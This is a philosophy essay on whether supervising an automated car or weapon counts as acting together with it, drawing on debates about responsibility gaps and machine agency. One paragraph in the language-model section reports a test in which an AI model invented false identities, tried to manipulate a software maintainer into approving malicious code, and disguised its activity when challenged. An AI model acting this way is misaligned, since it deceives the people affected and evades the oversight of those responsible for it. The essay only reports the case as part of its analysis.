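# Supervised Agency in Automated Cars and Weapons: Does Supervising a Machine Count as Acting With It?

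## The dispute and the problem of responsibility behind it

Something has supervised agency when it pursues goals under rules while an authority watches and can stop it or take over. A footballer under a referee has it, and some philosophers think that an automated car or a military robot has it too. They disagree about whether a person who gives such a machine a task and supervises its work is acting together with it, as two people do when they carry a sofa upstairs, or just using it. Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argued that the two act together, and Sebastian Köhler (2020) replied in *Instrumental Robots* that the person is just using the machine. The question belongs to the philosophy of action, but both philosophers came to it by asking who is responsible when such a machine hurts somebody.

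### Two crashes in 2016

Nyholm starts from two road accidents. In one, on 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google was testing as a self-driving car stopped on a main road in Mountain View, California, because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. After a few cars had passed, it edged back towards the middle of the lane and hit the side of a public bus coming up from behind. The car was moving at under 2 mph and the bus at about 15, according to the accident report quoted in Crowe's (2016) *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before contact but did not override the computer, because he too expected the bus to slow down or stop. Nobody was injured. Google's cars had been in minor collisions before, but other road users had been to blame. This time Google wrote, "We clearly bear some responsibility," in a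 statement quoted in the BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus*. It also changed the software so that its cars would be less likely to expect a bus or other large vehicle to give way.

The second accident killed Joshua Brown on 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida. A truck turned left across the path of his Tesla Model S, and the car went under the trailer. Brown had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping a car in its lane and controlling its speed. Tesla's statement, reprinted in full in Teslarati's *Tesla Model S driver using Autopilot killed after crash with tractor trailer*, said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Nyholm quotes the company as insisting that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Those words do not appear in the reprinted statement, but it makes a similar point when it says that anyone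 who turns Autopilot on must first acknowledge that "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". Tesla was still taking this line in 2023, when it answered press criticism in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* by quoting a driver who accepted that the car had been his responsibility.

Federal investigators attributed the crash to a wider range of causes than Tesla did. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* includes both the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention in the probable cause. The agency traced Brown's inattention to overreliance on the automation, and added that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

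In both cars, a machine did the driving and a human at the wheel was supposed to step in if needed. One company accepted some of the responsibility, while the other left it with the customer. Neither suggested holding the car responsible, and presumably nobody would have taken that suggestion seriously.

### The responsibility gap

In both accidents, there was at least a person or a company that could be held responsible. Some philosophers worry that as machines become more independent, there will be harms for which someone ought to be responsible but no one appears to be. They call this a responsibility gap, a term that Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit to Andreas Matthias (2004). The version most relevant here is about weapons and comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

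Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and acted for reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. The question is who should be charged when a machine does it.

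Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing. If we kill people and no one is answerable for the decision, we treat them like vermin and deny their relatives the explanation they are entitled to. On a more practical level, the rules of war, such as the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets, can work only if there is somebody they apply to. Sparrow accepts that freak accidents happen in any war and that sometimes no one is to blame for them, but he objects to a kind of weapon that would make it normal for no one to be to blame.

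He then considers who could be responsible, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

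That seems to leave the commanding officer, whom armed forces themselves prefer to hold responsible. There is good precedent for this, since an officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target and answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible as long as a weapon's "autonomy" means only that we can't predict what it will do. But the main argument for these weapons is that they will choose their own targets, and choose them well. Once they can, the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's decision.

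The last candidate for responsibility is the machine. For Sparrow, holding something responsible means treating it as a fit object of blame and punishment, and a thing can be punished only if it can suffer from the punishment. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is much harder to imagine it suffering in a way that would make us feel we had done it a serious wrong if it later turned out to be innocent. Building a machine that could suffer like that would also defeat the purpose, because its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death.

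Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child can make decisions that the commander does not control, but does not understand their moral significance well enough to be responsible for them. In the terms Köhler uses, children and animals are minimal agents, which act on their own goals but lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Normal adults have those capacities and are moral agents. Sparrow expects robot weapons to remain somewhere between mere tools and moral agents for the foreseeable future, and he concludes that using them would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who is blamed.

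Some writers look for a human who can take the responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons too.

Much of Sparrow's argument is about the future. He writes that the autonomous weapons of his own day "remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry", so he sees no responsibility gap in their use. He also grants that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects the speed of combat to push humans out of the decision. Nyholm is mostly concerned with machines that people can still stop or update, so his position is closer to Sparrow's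 than he makes it sound.

### Car users and the wish to punish

The stakes are more ordinary with cars, and the argument is more tentative. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2014) first consider the manufacturers. If manufacturers were mainly liable for every crash, they might stop developing cars that would save lives. This is a moral reason to limit their liability, though not to excuse a company that knowingly sells a defective car.

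Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept, as an interim solution, that the user of an automated car has a duty to watch the road and intervene for as long as this prevents accidents, but they question how long it will. They cite German figures of roughly one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres of driving. If automated cars do better, an otherwise idle user would have to stay alert for an event that happens about once in two million kilometres, and then react in time. If people typically cannot do this, they argue, blaming users for deaths they had no real chance of preventing is a kind of defamation. It is also unfair to single out the user whose car happens to crash, since every other user did the same things. In the long run, they favour having all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all of them impose the risk.

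Insurance pays victims but does nothing for people who want to see someone punished. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* is about that desire. Danaher argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Robots will cause more harm as they spread, but they are not fit objects of such blame, and their makers will often not be culpable enough to deserve it. The result is a retribution gap, in which people demand deserved punishment but no one deserves it. Danaher thinks the law can close the gap in compensation fairly easily, for example by making one party pay regardless of fault. The retribution gap is harder to close because the law cannot make someone deserve punishment for the sake of convenience. Danaher is predicting a mismatch between what people will want and what theories of punishment allow, not objecting to the machines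 as Sparrow does.

### The machine that acts on its own

Nyholm argues that all these writers picture the machine as acting on its own. Köhler explains how this picture produces a responsibility gap. The machine cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent. A human could be responsible only with some control over the outcome or some ability to foresee it, and the machine's own agency interferes with both. On this picture, the machine's decision comes between the people and the harm much as a free adult's decision would, but the machine, unlike the adult, cannot be blamed for it.

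The diagnosis fits Danaher well. He restricts his argument to robots that can do a lot without human input, and says that if robots were "little more than tools" there would be no gap, because whoever controlled them would be to blame. The diagnosis also fits Sparrow's future weapons. It seems to fit Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin less well, since their main worry about the duty to intervene is human attention and reaction time. That worry would arise with any machine that works reliably for years and then fails within a second, whether or not we call it an agent.

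Nyholm uses an example to show that unpredictability and lack of control do not by themselves remove human responsibility. Suppose you own a piece of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, and you know that it is dangerous and that you can neither predict nor control it. If you choose to switch it on and it injures somebody, you are responsible. So if automated systems threaten human responsibility at all, it must be because they are agents in some non-trivial sense. Sparrow could accept this, since his artillery case has the same structure and he says himself that mere randomness does not make a machine autonomous.

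The example depends on the owner knowing that the equipment is dangerous. Someone with good grounds for thinking it safe would be in a better position, and the user of a car with a long record of safe driving may be closer to that. But the example still shows that anyone who defends the idea of a responsibility gap has to explain what kind of agency the machine has and how it relates to the agency of the people around it. Nyholm suspects that "on its own" misdescribes that relation.

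### Acting together

The alternative to acting alone is acting with someone, which Köhler introduces with a pair of cases. Two people go for a walk together, while two others walk next to each other by coincidence. A film might show both pairs walking at the same pace, on the same path and the same distance apart, yet only the first pair is doing something together. Philosophers call this joint, shared or collaborative agency, and they disagree about what it takes. On most theories, the difference lies in the walkers' minds, in a set of linked attitudes called a shared intention. Likewise, the fact that a passenger and a car reached the shop at the same moment by the same route would not settle whether they drove there together.

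Co-agents also differ from overseers. Two partners in a game of doubles are co-agents because both play the match. The umpire is an overseer, who watches and can intervene but does not play. Nyholm explains supervision using a referee, an authority who makes sure that the players keep to the rules and who might otherwise step in and stop them. An overseer can have a great deal of influence and can also be at fault. A referee who ignores repeated dangerous tackles bears some responsibility for a player's broken leg, despite not playing in the match. One person can also fill both roles, as when a team captain directs the others while playing alongside them. We can therefore ask both whether someone who supervises a machine is answerable for what it does and whether they are taking part in it.

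Nyholm and Köhler both accept that automated cars and military robots are supervised agents but not moral agents, and that humans are responsible in the cases they discuss. They disagree about whether the humans and the machine are collaborating. Nyholm holds that they are, with the humans in charge, and that we should therefore work out who is responsible by looking at how we assign responsibility when several agents act together. Köhler denies this and holds that the human is using an instrument that happens to be an agent itself, like a working dog, so we should look to what we already think about people's responsibility for the things they use.

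## What kind of agency an automated car or weapon has

Nyholm and Köhler both start from the claim that automated cars and military robots are agents. Their debate depends on this claim, because the question of whether a person is collaborating with an object doesn't arise for something like a stone that the person set rolling. Both therefore need an account of agency that includes cars but excludes stones, and both take theirs from functionalism.

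### The functionalist account of agency

According to functionalism, a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In Köhler's example, seeing a beer in the fridge typically puts you in a certain state. If you also want a beer, that state typically sends you to the fridge. For a functionalist, anything in a state with those causes and effects represents that there is a beer in the fridge, whether the state belongs to a brain or a computer program.

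Köhler gets from mental states to agency using three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has representational states, which depict its surroundings, and motivational states, which specify how it requires them to be. It can also process the two together, so that it acts suitably when its surroundings don't match the specification. A weather station represents the temperature but has no target temperature. A thermostat also has a target and can turn on a heater to reach it, so it arguably meets all three conditions.

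Nyholm takes his simplest case from Pettit as well. A robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts each one it finds in a bucket. If it finds none, it keeps moving until one turns up. The robot represents the objects in the room, and its goal is to have the right ones in the bucket. It acts when the two don't match, as when one of those objects is still on the floor. It may be unable to do any other task or to work in any other setting.

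Köhler shows that a program without a body can also meet the conditions. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After enough training, it has a state that changes whenever the position on the board changes, and it uses this state and what it has learned about winning to choose a move. It also has a goal in the functional sense, because its moves reliably tend towards a won position. As long as the board does not match that goal, the program responds with another move.

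An automated car fits the same pattern. Its sensors and internal model represent the road, the destination is its goal, and it steers and brakes until it gets there. A military robot that searches an area for a certain type of target fits the pattern too. These are modest claims, and nobody in this debate is suggesting that machines such as AlphaGo Zero enjoy achieving their goals.

Köhler says that the conditions are easy to meet, which he thinks makes it more likely that current AI meets them. Someone could equally conclude that the conditions are too weak, since the thermostat seems to meet them too. One response is that agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, put a motion-sensitive light switch at the very bottom of the scale, with hardly any agency. They put two things somewhat higher: a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and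 finds a place to settle on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. This seems reasonable, and it makes the thermostat a problem only for someone who thinks that agency has to be impressive.

### Minimal agents and moral agents

For questions of responsibility, whether something is the kind of agent that can be responsible matters more than how much agency it has. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) calls agents that cannot be responsible "merely minimal agents", and credits them with beliefs, decisions and actions. He uses "decide" in a thin sense, in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. His examples of merely minimal agents are autonomous weapons, computer programs and groups, though he notes that some philosophers think groups can be responsible.

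Köhler shortens the term to "minimal agents". He leaves open which capacities distinguish moral agents from minimal agents, because philosophers disagree about this. He assumes, without arguing for it, that current AI lacks some of those capacities.

The word "minimal" is a little misleading, because Köhler defines minimal agents by something they lack, and they may have many other abilities. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, is a minimal agent, and so is a mouse.

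### Nyholm's ladder

Nyholm sorts agents more finely, by the functions they can perform. The lowest level is basic agency, which means pursuing goals on the basis of representations, as Pettit's robot does. An agent with principled agency also follows rules that exclude some ways of reaching its goal. A footballer, for example, wants the ball in the net but may not carry it there. An agent with supervised and deferential agency also acts under an authority it defers to, as a footballer defers to a referee. The highest level is responsible agency, which requires being able to understand criticism of one's actions and respond to it, either by changing course or by defending those actions on principles one thinks others could accept too.

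Any of these kinds of agency can be limited to a domain, such as traffic, so Nyholm's full name for the car's agency is "domain-specific supervised and deferential principled agency". He classifies his cases as follows.

| | Basic | Principled | Supervised and deferential | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Heads for a destination using its sensors and internal model | Keeps to traffic rules | The person inside can take over, or engineers monitor and update it | No |
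| Military robot | Pursues goals that officers set | Yes, though Nyholm gives no separate argument | Officers can stop using it, and engineers can alter it | No |
| Small child | Crosses the room to get to its toys | Follows its parents' rules | Parents watch and can step in | Not yet |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but can also act unsupervised | Yes |

The car and the child get the same answers, although the child can act in far more kinds of situation.

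Supervised agency fits oddly in a hierarchy of abilities, because it isn't an ability. If the referee goes home at half-time, the players can carry on exactly as before, but they are no longer supervised agents. Nyholm recognises this when he calls supervised agency "social", meaning that its definition mentions a relation to other agents. To find out whether a car is a supervised agent, someone would therefore have to examine both the car and who is watching it, including what that person is able to do.

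Being supervised doesn't make something more of an agent either. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* rates systems partly by their efficacy, their capacity to affect the world without anyone else's help. It gives a low score to a system that a human supervisor monitors and corrects, so on this measure a car would gain agency if its supervisor left. Nyholm uses the supervised level of agency differently, as the first step towards his claim that such machines collaborate with people.

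"Deferential" also covers different things. A child who stops when her father shouts recognises in some way that he is in charge, whereas a car defers in the sense that pressing the brake pedal stops it. Nyholm's definition covers both because it requires only that someone can stop the agent or that the agent can cede control.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Nyholm calls the car's agency principled because the car is "programmed to follow traffic rules strictly". That is easy to picture if an engineer has written an instruction never to cross a solid white line, but many systems now learn their tasks from data. Susanne Burri, whom Köhler quotes, says that such machines do not carry out their core tasks by a fixed procedure that a programmer wrote, and that they can use data to modify the procedure. Chai and Railton similarly note that foundation models, the large general-purpose models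 that underlie many recent AI agents, acquire their abilities from large amounts of data and not from pre-programmed rules.

A manufacturer can combine the two approaches by putting hand-written limits around a learned driving policy. Nyholm's description would then be true of the limits. A car that has learned everything it does, from reading the road to turning the wheel, is the harder case, because its behaviour might merely tend to fit traffic rules without being regulated by them.

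Having learned the rule can't disqualify the car. Most footballers learn the offside rule by playing, and many would struggle to state it exactly. Burri herself writes of a learning machine improving "the rules it follows". A better test, from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency*, is whether the car can fail to follow the rule, as an agent can fail to follow a norm but a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

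A car that learns by imitating recordings of human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs, will roll through them too. This breaks the law, but the car is doing what it learned to do, and nothing in it detects an error. It has picked up a habit that roughly coincides with the traffic rules. Suppose instead that the training penalised every rolling stop, and that the finished car brakes harder whenever it is about to overshoot the line. Something in this car functions as a rule, because it excludes some ways of reaching the destination. It should not matter to a functionalist that the rule exists as millions of numerical weights rather than a line of code.

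A learned policy can be principled in Nyholm's sense, but whether a particular one is depends on how its makers trained it and on what it does when it is close to breaking a rule. The same is true of weapons. Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers with full knowledge of what it is doing, clearly pursues goals, but it is much less clear that the laws of war regulate how it pursues them.

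If a car failed this test, Nyholm would have to drop "principled" and call its agency supervised and basic. This would have little effect on his argument about collaboration, which depends on who sets the car's goals and who supervises it. Neither of those depends on whether the car follows rules.

### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard thinks the category of minimal agents is a mistake, at least for weapons. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that Sparrow and others rely on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them. He summarizes the argument as a dilemma in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017).

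If an automated weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we might be wronging it by reprogramming it or sending it to fight our wars. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they should have known about it and could have done otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Neither case leaves a troubling gap in responsibility. Robillard favours the view that these weapons are not agents. He compares them to institutions, and says it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure is carried out by software or by an office building full of workers.

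But children and animals seem to be just what Robillard calls a "weird moral chimera". A three-year-old who hits her brother to get a toy back has decided to hit him, in the ordinary sense, yet we do not hold her responsible as we would an adult. Robillard could answer that she is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, which he defines as being able to respond to moral reasons and to bear responsibility and rights. But then his dilemma only separates moral agents from everything else, and something can be an agent without being a moral agent. His definition also combines features that can occur separately, since many people think that a dog has interests that count morally although it cannot be responsible for anything. Even the office building example gives him doubtful support, because Himmelreich counts groups as minimal agents too.

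Robillard also worries that talk of a weapon's decisions encourages designers and commanders not to examine their own. He may well be right, but his point is about the effects of such talk, and it would hold even if the weapons were agents.

### Does an agent need norms of its own?

Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude the car for a deeper reason. They model agency on living things and require an agent to be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, to be the active source of its interaction with them, and to regulate that interaction by its own norms. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards food. It continually rebuilds itself and its membrane, it propels itself, and the food is good for it because it would fall apart without any. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease fail the third condition, because they come from that person but aren't regulated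 by the person's norms. A kitten lying against its warm mother fails the second, because although it is getting what it needs, the mother is the one acting.

An automated car is arguably the active source of its movements. But it does not build or maintain itself, and getting to the supermarket matters only to the passenger. Barandiaran and colleagues say people usually call a robot an agent just because its parts move as a unit and its performance is useful or coherent by the designer's standards.

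Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, agree that agency involves norms but deny that the agent has to generate them. On their view, a wind-up toy is not an agent, because it processes no information and moves much as a thrown stone does. An electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways in certain circumstances is an agent in a limited sense, because it operates by rules and can fail to follow them. They think agency begins where a machine takes over some control of a situation, which a hammer never does. Their standard for agency may be even lower than List and Pettit's, because a toy car that turns left whenever it meets a wall need not have any goal.

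They set such a low bar for agency mainly for a methodological reason. They want to ask whether a machine can be a partner. If only conscious, intentional beings could act, every machine would be a mere tool by definition and there would be nothing to ask. This is a good reason not to begin with a strict definition, but it doesn't show that the strict definition is wrong.

Which definition is better probably depends on what we want it for. Someone who studies how minds arose from simple organisms has good reason to care about the difference between a bacterium and a car. But the worry about responsibility gaps arises as soon as a machine selects means or targets that no human selected. Whether the weapon has a stake in its own survival makes no difference to the commander's position. People also take many of their norms from others. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, provided the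 individual internalises the norm and is affected in some way by success or failure. A conscript has something to lose by failing to carry out an order, but it is hard to say what a car has to lose by going the wrong way.

This dispute matters more for Nyholm's view than for Köhler's. If the car is not an agent, the passenger cannot be collaborating with it. Köhler could give up the claim that the machine is an agent and still hold that it is an instrument.

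### Does an agent need to be conscious?

Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can act intentionally. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a version of this view that Manuel Velasquez developed for corporations. On his view, people have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes are literally in a conscious mind. We can speak of a corporation as if it had purposes, but this is an analogy or a legal convenience. Someone could say the same about a car that behaves as if it wanted to get to the station.

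Dung assumes instead that a system can act intentionally without being conscious, and admits that this is controversial. One advantage of this assumption is that we can study agency without first understanding consciousness. The alternative is awkward for animals, since we would have to settle whether a spider is conscious before we could say that it hunts. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes more generally that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Requiring consciousness also fits badly with the biological objection, since few people think that bacteria are conscious.

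None of this refutes Velasquez's distinction. Functionalists think a state's role is enough to make it a belief or a purpose, while Velasquez thinks the state must also be in a conscious mind. No fact about cars will settle this disagreement. Anyone who sides with Velasquez can read "agent" throughout this debate as "something that behaves as if it were an agent". They should then expect any joint action with such a thing to be "as if" joint action too.

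### Language-model agents

When Nyholm published his article in 2017, cars and military robots were the natural examples of machine agency. Much of the recent debate is about language models, especially language-model agents, which connect a model to memory, a planning method, and tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out tasks.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025), among the works most favourable to the agency of language agents, argues that many accounts of belief and desire imply that these systems have both. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking takes place in a sentence-like inner language. Language agents seem to fit this account literally, since they store their beliefs and plans as English sentences. Psychofunctionalists are the main holdouts, since they may not attribute beliefs to a system whose internal makeup differs so much from ours.

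List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further and asks whether an AI system could be an intentional agent that has alternative possibilities and whose intentional states cause what it does. List thinks free will consists of these conditions, and that we should apply them to machines as we do to people, by asking whether seeing the system this way helps explain its behaviour. He does not claim that any current system meets them, but he thinks free will in AI is much less far-fetched than it sounds.

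Others do not accept that machines have even beliefs. At a symposium in May 2026, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions (reported by Facal in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues, among other things, that a model's words might refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them.

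In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the biological account to language models. A language model does not maintain itself, its goals come from outside, and it can identify its errors when asked but does not notice them unprompted. Better performance would not refute this argument. Barandiaran and Almendros also concede that language models can "comfortably" count as agents on a functionalist view, which suggests that they disagree with functionalists more about what agency is than about what the models can do.

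To persuade a functionalist, Hattiangadi would also have to show that the system has no states that play the role of beliefs. Calling it statistical describes how it works, and it could work that way and still have such states. The case for attributing beliefs is in some ways easier to make for a car than for a chatbot. Doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world hardly apply to a car that tracks the bus in front of it with sensors and brakes when the bus does.

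Several recent authors describe profiles of agency instead of seeking a single verdict. Dung's has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including learning from the difference between what a system expected and what happened. They point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and dangerous if it had to consult a person before swerving. So it needs a lot of freedom over means, even though the passenger still picks the destination. Profiles like these show differences between systems that could sit on the same supervised rung of Nyholm's ladder. A language-model agent that needs human approval for every action may be excellent at planning and have almost no efficacy, while a car may plan only a short way ahead but move two tonnes of metal by itself.

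Himmelreich and Jeff Sebo use the word "minimal" differently. In Sebo's scheme, which Facal's report also covers, minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on them. Himmelreich's minimal agents already have beliefs, so they would be intentional agents in Sebo's scheme.

### Whether "minimal" still fits

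Nyholm denied that the car was a responsible agent partly because it could not discuss the reasons for and against its actions. Language-model agents can do this, at least outwardly. If you ask one why it deleted a file, it will give reasons, and if you object, it may defend itself or do things differently. Nyholm judges agents by the functions they can perform, so he can't easily dismiss this as mere behaviour.

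These systems can also be too resourceful to be naturally called minimal agents. Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was pursuing a goal in a cyber-security exercise. It researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several false identities, and tried to manipulate one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

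A system can be good at planning without being responsible for what it does. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent must be able to suffer from punishment, and being able to plan does not give a system that capacity. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require the ability to recognise one's reasons as reasons, reflect on them and reject them if they turn out to be bad. The Mythos 5 episode is not evidence for or against this ability. Adjusting one's story to avoid detection is different from accepting a criticism, but people also try to avoid detection, and we hold them responsible when they do. Even free will in List's sense would not be enough to make a system responsible, because philosophers usually treat free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

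Köhler defines minimal agents as lacking some capacity that responsibility requires, so the label still fits any system that lacks one, however clever it is. But he could assume that the AI of 2020 lacked one. That assumption is still safe for a car, but it now needs an argument for a language-model agent, and that argument will depend on which capacities responsibility requires. Lawmakers don't have to settle that question before deciding on legal agency, which Fourie separates from moral agency. Legal systems already let companies own property and make contracts without first deciding whether companies are moral agents.

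The two kinds of system may also merge. Suppose a manufacturer adds a language model to a car so that the car can tell the passenger why it braked. If the model only composes a plausible story afterwards, and the passenger's replies do not affect how the car drives, the car is no closer to responsible agency than before. If the car changed how it drove because the passenger's criticism was sound, Nyholm would have to reconsider his answer.

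## Nyholm's argument that supervised machines collaborate with people

Nyholm draws on the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. In 2012 the board told commanders that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, and that humans supervise every machine to some degree. A soldier who captures a bridge under orders makes many decisions along the way, but we wouldn't normally say he was acting on his own. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots are in a similar position. He begins with machines that are working as intended, rather than with a crash or an unlawful killing as many writers do, and asks how their agency relates to ours before asking whom to blame.

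### The argument in steps

Nyholm argues mostly through examples. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An automated car or military robot pursues goals on the basis of representations of its surroundings, so it is an agent, though not one that can be responsible for what it does.
2. Some human authority watches over the machine and can stop it or take over from it, so its agency is supervised.
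3. A supervised agent acts individually if it is pursuing a goal of its own, and collaborates with its supervisor if it is pursuing a goal that the supervisor set.
4. Humans set the goals of automated cars and military robots.
5. So these machines are collaborating with the humans who set their goals and supervise them.
6. In a collaboration of this unequal kind, responsibility lies with whoever initiates, supervises and manages it, provided that they are capable of being responsible.
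7. The humans are capable of being responsible and the machines are not, so the humans are responsible, and we only have to work out which humans.

Köhler presents the argument as if it went straight from step 2 to step 5, with supervised agency being a kind of collaborative agency. That version is easier to refute, because people often supervise others without collaborating with them, and Nyholm himself gives an example. But Köhler's main objection, that a driver may intend only to use the car, also applies to the full version.

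### What supervision consists of

Supervision consists of watching, stopping and taking over. A parent in the same room as a toddler can do all three, but a person supervising a machine can often do only some of them. A drone operator who has lost the link that carries her commands may still receive the drone's video, so she can watch the drone but not stop it. A passenger absorbed in a novel in an automated car may have a stop button within reach, but he isn't watching, and if he never learned to drive, he can't take over either.

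The difference between stopping a machine and taking over from it matters because stopping can be dangerous. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a car obeys a spoken order to stop by halting abruptly in the middle of a motorway. Someone who could steer that car onto the hard shoulder would have much more useful control than someone who could only stop it, but Nyholm's definition counts both as supervisors.

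Deference adds little to this, because anything that someone can stop counts as deferential under the definition. A guard dog that ignores its handler's whistle would qualify if the handler could still restrain it with a lead.

In particular cases, Nyholm describes supervisors who can step in and *would* do so if necessary. The second condition is not in the definition. The two drivers in the 2016 crashes could have stepped in, but neither did. Nyholm may imagine a more reliable supervisor, but his claims about that supervisor apply to real drivers only to the extent that they resemble that supervisor.

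The ability to stop a machine may also be of little use. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a response to Nyholm, de Jong (2019) points out that Andreas Matthias had a more demanding idea of supervision. Matthias thought that a human may be unable to supervise a machine that has more information and works faster, even if the human could switch it off. He could agree with Nyholm that someone is able to switch the machine off, but he worried that doing so, or doing without the machine, is sometimes unrealistic.

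### Who sets the goal

Step 3 rests on two examples. In one, a small child plays with her toys because she wants to, while her parents watch her. In the other, a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly. She is supervised just as much in both cases. Yet Nyholm says that she plays on her own, whereas the raking is collaborative, even if she does most of the work, because she is serving a goal that her parent set.

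Supervision is not enough for collaboration, even on Nyholm's own account. He explains supervision with the example of a referee, who oversees a match without playing in it. By Nyholm's test, the referee is not collaborating with the players, since they try to score because they want to win, not because the referee gave them that goal.

It is less clear that giving someone a goal turns an overseer into a participant. Suppose a PE teacher tells her class to play a football match and then referees it. She has set the goal, is watching, and can stop the game, so she meets both of Nyholm's conditions, yet she is no more playing football than an ordinary referee is. Nyholm could say that the teacher and her pupils are having a PE lesson together, and that the match is the pupils' part of it. That sounds right, but the parallel claim about cars would be that the passenger and the car are making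 a shopping trip together while the car does the driving. This is weaker than saying that they are driving together, and the crash happens in the driving part of the trip.

The raking example has a similar problem. If the father only watches, it would be more natural to say that the child raked the leaves *for* him, whereas she is raking them *with* him if he picks up a second rake. In the reverse case, a girl decides to bake a cake, and her father, who is supervising, ends up stirring the mixture. They are baking together, even though the idea and the goal were hers. Nyholm could fairly say that the father is now doing more than supervising, but that suggests that joining in matters more than whose idea it was.

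Nyholm distinguishes his two examples by who took the initiative and whose goals or wishes lay behind it. But suppose a father who wants an hour's peace sends his daughter off to play with her train set. He took the initiative and her playing serves his purpose, but she is still playing on her own. The test therefore has to be about the goal that the supervised agent is actually pursuing. The daughter is trying to build a railway, not to give her father some peace. The car is heading for the shop that the passenger chose, so it easily passes this stricter test.

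Others object to the word "collaboration". A paper summarised by CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn, argues that the concept assumes parties of similar status, who are capable of comparable kinds of intentional action, moral agency or responsibility, or who at least behave as if they were. Nyholm rejects this assumption, since he is explicitly discussing collaborations in which one party has authority over the other. He seems to be right. A father and a four-year-old can rake leaves together, although only the father could be responsible if something went wrong.

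### The cars and the military robots

Nyholm applies the argument to two car cases, which Köhler calls Driver and Company. In Driver, someone travels in a car in autopilot mode, supervises the driving, and would take over or give different instructions if necessary. Nyholm bases this case on the Tesla crash and thinks the human in the car is responsible, much as Tesla said. In Company, someone travels in a car whose makers monitor its performance and regularly update it until it drives the way they think it should. Nyholm bases this case on the Google crash and thinks the people who make and update the car are mainly responsible.

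There are two military cases as well. In one, commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it does not help achieve them. In the other, the robot's designers also pay close attention to whether the officers are satisfied, and modify the robot to suit them better.

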